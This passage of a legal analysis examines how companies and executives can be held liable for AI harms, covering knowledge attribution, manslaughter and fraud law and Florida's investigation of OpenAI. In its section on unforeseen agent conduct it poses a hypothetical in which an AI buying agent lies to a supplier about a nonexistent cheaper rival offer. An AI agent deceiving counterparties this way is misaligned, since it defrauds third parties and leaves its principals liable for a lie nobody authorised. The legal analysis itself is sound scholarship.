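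The trial judge had told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that jurors could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. Bownes rejected the objection, reasoning that large companies divide information among their employees and so can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all of it.

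Jurors could not combine employees' intent in the same way. They had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To judge indifference, they could look at how the bank trained its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings. A company can therefore be guilty even if no single employee is, but only if how it operates shows a similar contempt for the law.

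The case supports pooling less strongly than it first appears to. A teller testified that one of the head tellers knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed no report because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jurors believed this, they did not need to combine different employees' knowledge, although the head teller's acquittal suggests they may have doubted it.

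Other courts have refused to pool knowledge to prove fraud. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of hiding conflicts of interest and sued under the False Claims Act, a civil statute against cheating the government. The Act requires knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The court held that the government could not prove this by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" from different company officials, according to Crowell & Moring's *“Collective Knowledge” Rejected* (2010). The court threw out a $6.49 million verdict and ordered a new trial, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) reported.

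In securities fraud cases, some courts likewise look for a guilty official among those who made or approved the false statement. The Seventh Circuit allowed for an exception in *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), reasoning that if General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, investors would not need to name the guilty official, because somebody senior must have known. An AI company that announced an outside safety audit that never took place would be in much the same position.

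The courts' resistance to pooling employees' knowledge makes sense for fraud. Two employees who each know half the truth have not lied, even if a third employee's statement is false. Pooling is easier to justify in deciding whether a company had warning of a physical danger, because the company decides how its staff pass on warnings.

### The directing mind in English law

English criminal law starts from the rule that only people who represent a company's "directing mind and will" count as the company, which usually means the board and perhaps a few top executives. In *Tesco v. Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager should have noticed. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was another person's fault and Tesco itself had taken proper precautions. The House of Lords,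 then the highest court, held that the manager was "another person" because he ran only one shop among hundreds and was not part of the company's directing mind.

This rule favours large companies. The owner of a corner shop probably runs it herself, so the company is guilty if she is, while a multinational's directors may never hear of the decision that caused the harm. Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes in 2023, and section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 then widened it for every offence. Section 250 took effect on June 29, 2026, and makes a company guilty if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The old directing-mind rule still applies alongside it.

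A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running or making decisions about a substantial part of the organization's activities. Job titles don't matter, and the definition can include people in strategic compliance roles, according to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). At an AI developer, the head of safety testing would probably qualify, but an individual tester would not.

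Section 250 is narrower than American federal law because junior employees don't count, but broader because the manager need not have meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that a company could in theory be guilty of a fraud in which a senior manager stole its own money. Good compliance procedures are no defence, although they may persuade prosecutors not to bring a case. As of May 2026, prosecutors had brought no case under the 2023 version, so judges had not decided how far down a company the definition of "senior manager" reaches.

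Section 250 has limited reach over American developers. The Home Office explains that a company based and operating abroad does not become liable for conduct wholly overseas just because the manager responsible is, for example, a British citizen. In civil cases, English employers are liable for their employees' torts whatever those employees' rank, so the directing-mind rule matters mainly for crimes.

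### One release under each rule

Suppose a company is about to release a medical chatbot that sometimes tells diabetics to take ten times the right dose of insulin. A tester has logged the fault but thinks the release is months away. A product manager knows the chatbot goes out on Friday but hasn't read the log. The chief executive knows neither fact. After the release, a patient follows the chatbot's advice and dies.

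The patient's family would have a strong negligence claim, because a reasonable company makes sure that whoever releases a medical product has seen the test results. The table gives the likely results for a claim or offence that requires recklessness. Its last column gives the likely results if the tester had emailed a warning to the product manager and the manager had released the chatbot anyway.

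| Rule | Nobody connects the two facts | The product manager ignores a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior, without pooling | Not reckless, because nobody both knew of the danger and released the chatbot | Reckless, through the product manager |
| Pooled knowledge, as in *Bank of New England* | The company knew both facts, but is reckless only if its failure to connect them shows flagrant indifference | Reckless, with no need for pooling |
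| Model Penal Code rule for serious crimes | Not guilty | Guilty only if the product manager is a high managerial agent, or someone of that rank tolerated the release |
| California punitive damages | Not available | Available only if the product manager is a managing agent, or someone of at least that rank approved |
| *Tesco v. Nattrass* | Not guilty | Not guilty, because the product manager is not the directing mind |
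| Section 250 | Not guilty, because no senior manager was reckless | Guilty if the product manager counts as a senior manager |

Rules that count only senior staff's knowledge as the company's give it a reason to keep bad news from them. Wilful blindness does not cover executives whose company never sends them test results. The test of organizational indifference handles this case better, because jurors can ask why the tester's log never reached them.

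### When executives are personally liable

An executive is liable for a wrong she personally commits, orders or approves, even if she did it entirely for the company's benefit, but not merely because the company is liable. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the board of a California housing complex made a resident disconnect the outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary. An intruder attacked her that night. The California Supreme Court held that the directors could be personally liable for negligence if they knew of the danger and acted unreasonably, but not simply for sitting on the board. The plaintiffs who have sued Sam Altman over ChatGPT similarly need to show what he did himself. In the insulin example, the chief executive did not take part in the mistake, so she would probably escape liability on this ground unless she had ordered the release without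 waiting for the tests.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes further, because it can make officers criminally liable for a violation they had the authority to prevent or correct and failed to. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the officer took part in the violation or meant it to happen, although an officer who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the government prosecuted John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, because rats had got into food at a warehouse in Baltimore. Inspectors had warned him about two of the company's warehouses, and he said he had left the cleaning to subordinates he trusted. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction and fines totalling $250.

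Later punishments have been heavier. Two executives of an Iowa egg producer were each sentenced to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). But the doctrine applies only under certain statutes, mainly those that protect public health and the environment, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI in general. The food and drug statute used against Park also covers medical devices, including some software. If the insulin chatbot counts as a device and its release broke that statute, the chief executive could be guilty of a misdemeanour even though she knew neither fact.

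Directors also have a duty to monitor the company. This duty is named after *In re Caremark* (1996), a decision from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. A lower Delaware court held in *In re McDonald's* (2023) that officers such as chief executives also have a duty to monitor.

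Shareholders usually bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the patient's family. The claims are also hard to win, because proving carelessness is not enough. The chatbot company's directors would probably not be liable if it had a sensible system for reporting dangerous test results and one report got lost, but they might be if it had no way to get such results to the board.

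### When an AI agent does what nobody foresaw

All these rules require a person who knew something or should have known it. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to buy parts at the lowest price, and the agent tells a supplier that a rival has offered to charge 20% less. No such offer exists, but the supplier believes the agent and cuts its price. If a human buyer had told this lie, the company would be liable for fraud through respondeat superior. But no employee knew of the agent's statement or expected the agent to lie. California bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but the supplier would still have to prove scienter.

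Singapore's highest court faced a simpler version of this question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a software fault on a currency exchange, a company's trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the program's owner must have known such a price was a mistake. A majority of the judges looked at what the programmer had known, mainly when he wrote the program, and ruled against the exchange. That approach works for a program that follows its author's instructions exactly, but it is less useful when an AI agent generates a deceptive statement that nobody wrote.

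*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines crimes in which an AI agent hires people online to carry out physical tasks. Krook assesses the liability of the user, the developer, the hired worker and the agent in five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, one is clear liability, ten depend on what the person knew or intended, and nine are no liability or very little chance of it. The count exaggerates the gap in liability, because five of those nine outcomes concern the agent, which cannot be a defendant. Krook rejects making it one. If a court punished a single copy, the user could open a new chat, and punishing the whole model would penalize copies that had done nothing wrong.

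Most other proposals try to hold the people behind the agent responsible. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would use objective standards. Where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the AI acted reasonably. They argue that the law considers defendants' mental states mainly to protect human freedom, such as the freedom to speak without fear of liability for an honest mistake, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, for example, they would ask whether its developer took care over training data, filters and testing, not whether the chatbot acted with malice.

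The main objection is that this turns fraud and recklessness into negligence. Fear of liability can deter a company's people from useful work, and a careless company could face the stigma and penalties meant for a dishonest one. Reasonable care could also be too lenient a test. The parts company would be liable for a human buyer's lie however well it had trained her, so it might reduce its liability by using an AI agent instead. Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should be able to lower a duty of care this way. They would also let courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption could help the supplier, because false claims about rival offers are a familiar risk of hard bargaining, even if nobody at the parts company thought of it.

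Mukherjee and Chang would treat a system's goals, like its safety features and predictions, as evidence of human fault. Those goals show in its training data and its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training. A reward for evading copyright protections would suggest intent to infringe, while a goal of maximizing engagement "at all costs" might suggest recklessness or negligence. This approach keeps the law's existing standards and relies on evidence that a plaintiff can obtain in discovery.

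This part of Mukherjee and Chang's proposal is weakest where a system has learned behaviour that its developers neither expected nor wanted. The parts company's instruction to find the lowest price was lawful. If a court inferred an intent to deceive from that instruction, almost any commercial goal could become evidence of fraud. Mukherjee and Chang also model this part of the proposal on the doctrine of collective knowledge, which the D.C. Circuit refused to use for this purpose.

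The supplier would do best if the court attributed the agent's conduct to the company as if it were an employee's. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law already assigns intent without examining anyone's actual state of mind. Companies can be guilty of crimes, and American statutes recognize contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review. A court could therefore treat an AI's act as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the AI is conscious or making it a legal person. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) when it rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, although the claim against the airline required only carelessness.

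Rhode Island bill S0358 would go further by making developers liable to people other than the user if the AI's conduct would be negligent or intentional in a human. The bill would also presume that the AI had the necessary mental state unless the developer proved otherwise. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) objects that a developer could be liable despite taking considerable care. The bill was before a state senate committee in June 2025.

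The same objection applies to attribution generally. Mukherjee and Chang note that legal agency requires the consent of two persons, and that respondeat superior normally passes on the guilt of a human employee. An AI has no guilt to pass on, so the court would have to invent it, and the result would be close to strict liability. That result is acceptable when the supplier only wants its money back, because the company would owe the same amount if a human buyer had lied. A criminal conviction or punitive damages would be much harder to justify if the company took every reasonable precaution and its employees were all honest.

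## Criminal charges when people die

A company that carelessly causes a death usually owes only compensation. The death can be a crime only if the company's fault was much worse than ordinary carelessness, which a prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt. In the United States, most killings fall under state law, which divides unintended killings into offences by degree of fault.

### From criminal negligence to murder

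New York's Penal Law has a separate offence for each degree.

| Offence | Wording | The defendant's state of mind | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminally negligent homicide | "with criminal negligence, he causes the death of another person" | Failed to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk | 4 years |
| Manslaughter in the second degree | "He recklessly causes the death of another person" | Noticed the risk and ignored it | 15 years |
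| Murder in the second degree (one of several forms) | "Under circumstances evincing a depraved indifference to human life", he recklessly creates "a grave risk of death" and so kills someone | Noticed the risk and did not care whether anyone died | Life |

The Model Penal Code describes the worst reckless killings as showing "extreme indifference to the value of human life". States differ in how they name the offences. California's involuntary manslaughter requires only criminal negligence, for example, while manslaughter in many other states requires recklessness.

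For the two lesser offences, the defendant's conduct must be a "gross deviation" from that of a reasonable person. A civil jury decides whether the defendant took less than reasonable care, but a criminal jury must also decide how much less. In *People v. Cabrera* (2008), New York's highest court threw out the conviction of a 17-year-old driver who had taken a bend too fast and crashed, killing three passengers. Speeding round a bend is a good basis for a negligence suit, but the judges held that it was not criminal negligence without something worse. A developer that tested a medical chatbot's dosage advice for six weeks when ten would have been reasonable may be negligent, but a prosecutor would struggle to show a gross deviation. A developer that released the chatbot without checking any doses would be at much greater risk of conviction.

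Jurors can disagree with prosecutors about whether a defendant was aware of the risk. Nathan Hall, a ski-lift worker, skied out of control and killed another skier, and Colorado charged him with reckless manslaughter. The state's supreme court ruled in 2000 that a jury could find he had known of the danger. The jury convicted him only of criminally negligent homicide, and he received 90 days in jail.

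*People v. Knoller* (2007) shows how someone can commit murder without intending to kill. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, recounts that Marjorie Knoller kept two huge dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People repeatedly warned her that they were dangerous, and in about 30 incidents the dogs threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. She admitted she was too weak to hold them, but kept walking them without muzzles until they killed a neighbour. The California Supreme Court held that this kind of murder requires awareness of endangering someone's life, not just of risking serious injury. A judge later reinstated Knoller's murder conviction and sentenced her to 15 years to life. Her husband, who was out when the dogs attacked, was guilty only of involuntary manslaughter.

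According to Just Security, an AI developer would probably face criminal charges only after a similar history of repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm and a decision not to add a feasible safeguard. Murder convictions over the way a business operated are extremely rare. In 1985 an Illinois judge convicted three managers of Film Recovery Systems of murder after a worker died of cyanide poisoning. An appeals court overturned the verdicts in 1990 because the judge had also convicted the managers of recklessness for the same conduct, and a finding of recklessness was inconsistent with the knowledge required for murder. The managers later pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter.

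### Culpable negligence in Florida

Florida has no general offence of criminally negligent homicide. Its manslaughter statute covers the "killing of a human being by the act, procurement, or culpable negligence of another", and an individual can ordinarily be sentenced to up to 15 years in prison. Under the state's standard jury instructions, culpable negligence must be "gross and flagrant", and the defendant must have followed a course of conduct that he knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. A jury can therefore convict someone who did not notice the danger, but only if the danger was extreme.

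The punitive damages in *Benavides v. Tesla* required about the same level of fault. A Florida jury has therefore already found a technology company roughly that culpable, although a prosecutor would have to meet a higher burden of proof.

Florida's version of murder by extreme indifference is harder to apply to a company. The jury instructions require an act done from "ill will, hatred, spite, or an evil intent", which would exclude almost any decision to release a product.

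### The investigation of OpenAI

On April 9, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI that covered the Florida State University shooting (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). On April 21, he told a press conference in Tampa that the state had also opened a criminal investigation. It appeared to be the first criminal investigation of the company (Caputo, 2026, *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting*).

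Prosecutors had already read the conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman. Caputo reports that about two hours before the attack, Ikner asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university. He then asked how many victims it usually takes to attract national news coverage and when the student union was busiest. Three minutes before the shooting, he asked how to release the safety catch on a shotgun, and ChatGPT answered. Uthmeier said that if a person had given those answers, his office would be charging that person with murder.

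Uthmeier's publicly stated legal theory is aiding and abetting. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites the state's rule that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. At the press conference, Uthmeier also described a broader inquiry into "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what" (*Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, Michigan Public, 2026). He wanted to hold people accountable if they knew such events might happen and chose profit anyway. He conceded that this was uncharted territory and that he did not know whether OpenAI had committed a crime.

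The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials, dated March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten to harm themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police. It also demanded organization charts for three dates, a list of the employees working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. A second subpoena was to cover Ikner's account. The policies and staffing records would show who was responsible for handling threats and what rules they were supposed to follow. The published list of requested records does not include safety tests or staff warnings about ChatGPT's design, so prosecutors would probably need further subpoenas to prove what anyone knew about the danger.

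OpenAI denies responsibility. A spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told NPR that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available in public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She said the company gave the police information about the suspect's account after the shooting and was still cooperating. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the civil cases. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing, among other things, that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

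The investigation has grown since April and now includes the killing of two University of South Florida students, whose accused killer also asked ChatGPT questions, according to WUFT (2026). On September 8 Uthmeier said his office was still examining how much executives had known, as reported by Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*. The same day he called for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. These would include fines, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that nobody had drafted the bill and that legislators could not consider one before March 2027 without a special session. The proposal suggests that existing law may not give him what he wants, although he has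 not said so. Later that month he asked for an injunction in his separate civil case, according to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

No criminal charge against OpenAI or its staff had become public by early December 2026. Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder, and Chaney (2026) reports in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* that Ikner's trial has moved to June 2027. Prosecutors can charge an accomplice before there is a verdict on Ikner, but they would have to prove at the accomplice's trial that Ikner committed the crime.

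### Why recklessness does not make an accomplice

To convict an accomplice, Florida jurors must find that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did something to assist or encourage it. Recklessness does not meet this standard, because a company can accept the danger that somebody will misuse its product without wanting the crime to succeed. Proof that OpenAI's managers released ChatGPT knowing that some users might plan attacks with it would therefore not make them accomplices to Ikner's attack.

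In the California case *People v. Lauria* (1967), Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes who used it to take calls from clients. He tolerated them "as long as they paid their bills", but he charged them no more than anyone else and did them no special favours. An appeals court held that this was not enough to show that he intended to further their crimes. In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026) thinks that OpenAI's developers would have the same defence, however foreseeable occasional tragedies may be.

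The defence may fail in a murder case, because the judges in *Lauria* suggested that a jury may infer intent from the supplier's knowledge alone if the crime is serious enough. A gun dealer who sells a rifle to a man who has just said he will kill his wife could hardly plead indifference. But the supplier has to know of the plan, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's conversations before the attack.

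A shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 comes closer. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Michigan Public, OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account months earlier, and worried staff considered calling the police but did not. That would be evidence of knowledge, at least of a possible danger, but poor evidence of assistance, because OpenAI banned the account and failing to report a threat does not ordinarily count as aiding a crime.

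Federal courts also look for a purpose. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided terrorism by leaving the group's supporters on their platforms. The case was civil, but the U.S. Supreme Court drew on criminal law and required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. Just Security compares two prosecutions to illustrate such participation. Employees of Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote advertisements for prostitution to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on avoiding moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others on various counts. FedEx, according to its indictment, kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. But it gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers.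 Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

OpenAI looks much more like FedEx. It offers ChatGPT to everyone, and hardly any of its users are planning a murder. Prosecutors could reply that ChatGPT wrote its answers for Ikner individually, much as Backpage's staff edited ads for individual advertisers. But Backpage's employees understood what they were editing and why, whereas no employee wrote ChatGPT's answers. A program's helpfulness is not evidence that its developers wanted the user to kill anyone.

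In 1993, a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland using instructions from a manual called *Hit Man*, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin Press. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the company from a claim of aiding and abetting. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended would-be killers to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and its policies forbid using its products this way.

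Uthmeier's comparison with a person is therefore less damaging to OpenAI than it sounds. A friend who answered Ikner's questions that morning would probably have guessed what he was planning, but the friend would be guilty of murder in Florida only if he meant to help. Sheppard would change the law so that prosecutors could rely on a "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind, for instance when a chatbot receives clear signs of a coming crime and assists anyway. The main difficulty with her idea is that she leaves open whom the state would punish. Unless the people behind the chatbot were also at fault, the state would be punishing a company for an intention that nobody in it had.

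### What a manslaughter charge would need

Manslaughter by culpable negligence fits Uthmeier's broader inquiry better, because it does not require that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks a compelling case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognized the risks and did not take them seriously enough. He told AFP that a conviction without them was possible in theory but would be difficult in practice (*Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?*, The Star, 2026). The legal experts AFP consulted considered negligence and recklessness the most plausible charges and said these are often misdemeanours, although manslaughter is a felony in Florida.

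Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, think the state is looking for a record like the one a New Mexico jury saw in a civil case against Meta. That record included evidence that the company knew of specific harms to children, received repeated warnings, and kept the designs that caused the harm while misleading the public. A comparable record at OpenAI would have to predate April 2025 and concern violent users. Warnings that ChatGPT flattered people too much or worsened delusions would be less useful because Ikner's last questions were mostly practical.

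Causation may be an even bigger obstacle. Reason's opinion article *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that Ikner could have found everything he asked about with a basic internet search, and that a refusal would not have stopped a motivated criminal. This is a strong argument against a manslaughter charge, because the state must prove that OpenAI's negligence caused the deaths. Vandana Joshi has the same problem in her civil suit, though she needs only to show that causation is more likely than not. The argument is weak against a charge of aiding and abetting, since an accomplice's help need not be necessary. Krook cites an English case, *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the court said that a husband could give enough encouragement by replying "oh goody" to someone who says he intends to kill the husband's wife.

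Florida's aiding and abetting theory requires an intention that nobody has shown. Its manslaughter theory requires much less of a guilty mind, but the state would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a more careful company would have prevented the attack. Section 230 could be a further obstacle if a court treats ChatGPT's answers as other people's information, because the statute's exception for criminal prosecutions covers only federal ones. *When AI advice enters a murder case* (Man, 2026) reports that scholars told Politico criminal liability would be much harder to establish than liability in the civil cases. On the public evidence they are right, and a conviction of OpenAI over this shooting looks unlikely.

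### Ford, PG&E and Uber

Prosecutors have before tried to hold companies responsible for deaths caused by technology. In August 1978, a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway, and three teenage girls died in the fire. The local prosecutor charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide, which carried a maximum total fine of $30,000. A jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

The Ford case established that a state could try a manufacturer for homicide, but the acquittal is weak evidence about what a jury would do with a full set of internal warnings. Indiana's reckless homicide law was newer than the car, so the prosecutor could not convict Ford simply for designing it and had to focus on the company's failure to repair the car or warn its owners in the weeks before the crash. The judge also excluded many of Ford's internal documents, and Ford argued that the van had been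 going so fast that other small cars would have caught fire too. Just Security reads the acquittal as a sign that the bar is high, because the jury did not think that Ford's knowledge and inaction amounted to criminal recklessness, but the jury had a narrower question to decide.

In June 2020 the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise, had started in November 2018 when a worn hook, nearly a century old, broke on one of PG&E's transmission towers. The company paid a fine of about $3.5 million and $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. Prosecutors charged no individual. The fine was a tiny part of what PG&E's negligence cost it, because the company separately agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with victims of this and other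 fires.

PG&E's own equipment started the fire, and its neglect led to the deaths without an intervening crime by anyone else. The nearest AI equivalent is a medical chatbot that tells patients to take fatal doses, or an agent that shuts down a hospital's ventilators. A chatbot that answers a gunman's questions is less similar because the gunman commits the killings.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is the closest precedent in terms of technology. A self-driving Uber test car hit her in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be watching the road, but investigators found that her phone had been streaming a television show. In March 2019 a county prosecutor said there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to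 the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The National Transportation Safety Board put the immediate blame on Vasquez but also criticized Uber's safety culture. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, and a manager had emailed executives about unsafe practices a few days before the crash. These facts resemble the evidence that supports recklessness in a civil case. The prosecutor gave no detailed reasons for clearing Uber, so it is hard to infer the legal threshold from the decision. The decision does suggest that when a company relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, the person is easier to charge than the company.

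### Corporate manslaughter in Britain

Under the United Kingdom's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty of an offence if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the company's conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected" in the circumstances. How senior managers ran those activities must be a substantial element in the breach. Jurors must consider whether the company broke health and safety law, and they may consider whether its attitudes or accepted practices encouraged this.

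The 2007 Act does not require anyone in the company to have a guilty mind. In the earlier insulin example, the company escapes liability under rules that require one reckless person, because nobody connected the fault with the release date. Under the Act, prosecutors could argue that senior managers caused the death by running a company in which test results never reached the people who released the product.

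A court can impose an unlimited fine and order the company to publicize its conviction. Sentencing guidelines for England and Wales give a range of £180,000 to £20 million. The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, was fined £385,000 in 2011 after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. Most companies convicted since have also been small or medium-sized, partly because senior managers' role is easier to prove when they supervise the work themselves. The Act does not apply to individuals, so prosecutors must charge them with ordinary manslaughter.

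The Act would be much less useful after a mass shooting. English courts usually hold that a free and deliberate act by an informed adult breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared heroin for another adult, because the victim had chosen to inject it. A chatbot company could make the same argument about a gunman, though less convincingly about a suicidal child.

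### Why prosecutors seldom charge companies with homicide

Besides the burden of proof, prosecutors face rules of attribution that often require them to find one guilty employee, which makes a company harder to convict than a person. Prosecuting a company is also expensive. The Indiana prosecutor who charged Ford had a budget of about $20,000 and relied on volunteers, while a former Watergate prosecutor led Ford's defence team.

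The punishment a company would face may hardly justify the effort of prosecuting it. Perry reports that Uthmeier said you "can't lock up a company behind bars". Florida's ordinary maximum fine for manslaughter is $10,000 a count, though a court can raise it to double the offender's gain or the victim's loss. For the two deaths at Florida State University, the ordinary maximum would be $20,000.

Charges other than homicide are often easier to prove or settle. After the 1996 ValuJet crash in the Everglades killed 110 people, Florida prosecutors charged SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, with 110 counts of manslaughter and 110 of third-degree murder. SabreTech's workers had prepared oxygen generators for shipping without their safety caps. In 2001 the state dropped all 220 counts, and SabreTech pleaded no contest to a hazardous-waste offence and agreed to give $500,000 to charity. After two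 crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, federal prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud aviation regulators, not with homicide.

Supporters of more prosecutions can argue that a rich company may treat compensation as a cost of doing business, and that most civil suits end in settlements without a public finding of fault. A guilty plea like PG&E's puts the company's responsibility on record. Prosecutors can also subpoena documents before anyone has filed a lawsuit. Tokson expects that even a modest sentence would seriously damage a company's reputation. Penalties can be large when legislatures allow it or when prosecutors combine charges. In 2012, BP agreed to pay $4 billion when it pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and several other offences over the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

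One objection to prosecution is that it is harsh to convict an AI company, without fair warning, of a gross deviation from a testing standard that did not exist when it acted. Shareholders also pay the fine, even if they knew nothing of the danger. Fear of prosecution could discourage developers from recording the faults they find. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told AFP that regulation by Congress and the federal government would be "a much more sensible system". Sheppard asks whether prosecutions would give an advantage to less ethical developers in rival countries.

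Most of these objections are much weaker when a company has ignored a specific warning that people could die. It does not need an industry standard to know that a medical chatbot should not recommend fatal doses, and it has no good reason to be surprised by a charge if its own tester reported the fault. Such cases are also the easiest to prove. Charging more companies over dangers they failed to foresee would be harder to justify, particularly while the fines are too small to change how a large developer behaves.

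## Testing for fraud: false statements about safety and capability

A lie can be easier to prove than the cause of a death, as the prosecution of Boeing over the 737 Max illustrates.

Common-law fraud, which judges developed for civil suits, requires the plaintiff to prove a false statement of fact, materiality, scienter, intent to induce reliance, justified reliance and loss. Suppose a developer publishes "We tested this model and found no serious risk". A hospital reads this, buys the model to examine scans, and discovers that it misses one tumour in five.

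### Fact, opinion, sales talk and promises

Suppose the developer of a model that reads medical scans says, "We tested this model and found no serious faults." Whether it tested the model is a matter of fact, and the statement is false if it tested only an earlier version. What the testers found is also a fact, so the statement is probably false if one of them reported missed tumours as a grave danger. But whether a fault is "serious" is partly a judgement. A developer that knew of a rare fault and honestly thought it minor has given an opinion, even if most doctors would disagree.

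The leading American case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never asked a lawyer.

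Adding "we believe" to its sentence would therefore give the developer little protection if nobody had run a test. But the developer would not have to mention every doubt. The justices gave the example of a junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. One tester's doubts among a team of seven would be much the same, unless that tester was the only one who had looked at tumours. *Omnicare* interpreted a statute on share offerings, but appeals courts have applied its reasoning to other securities claims.

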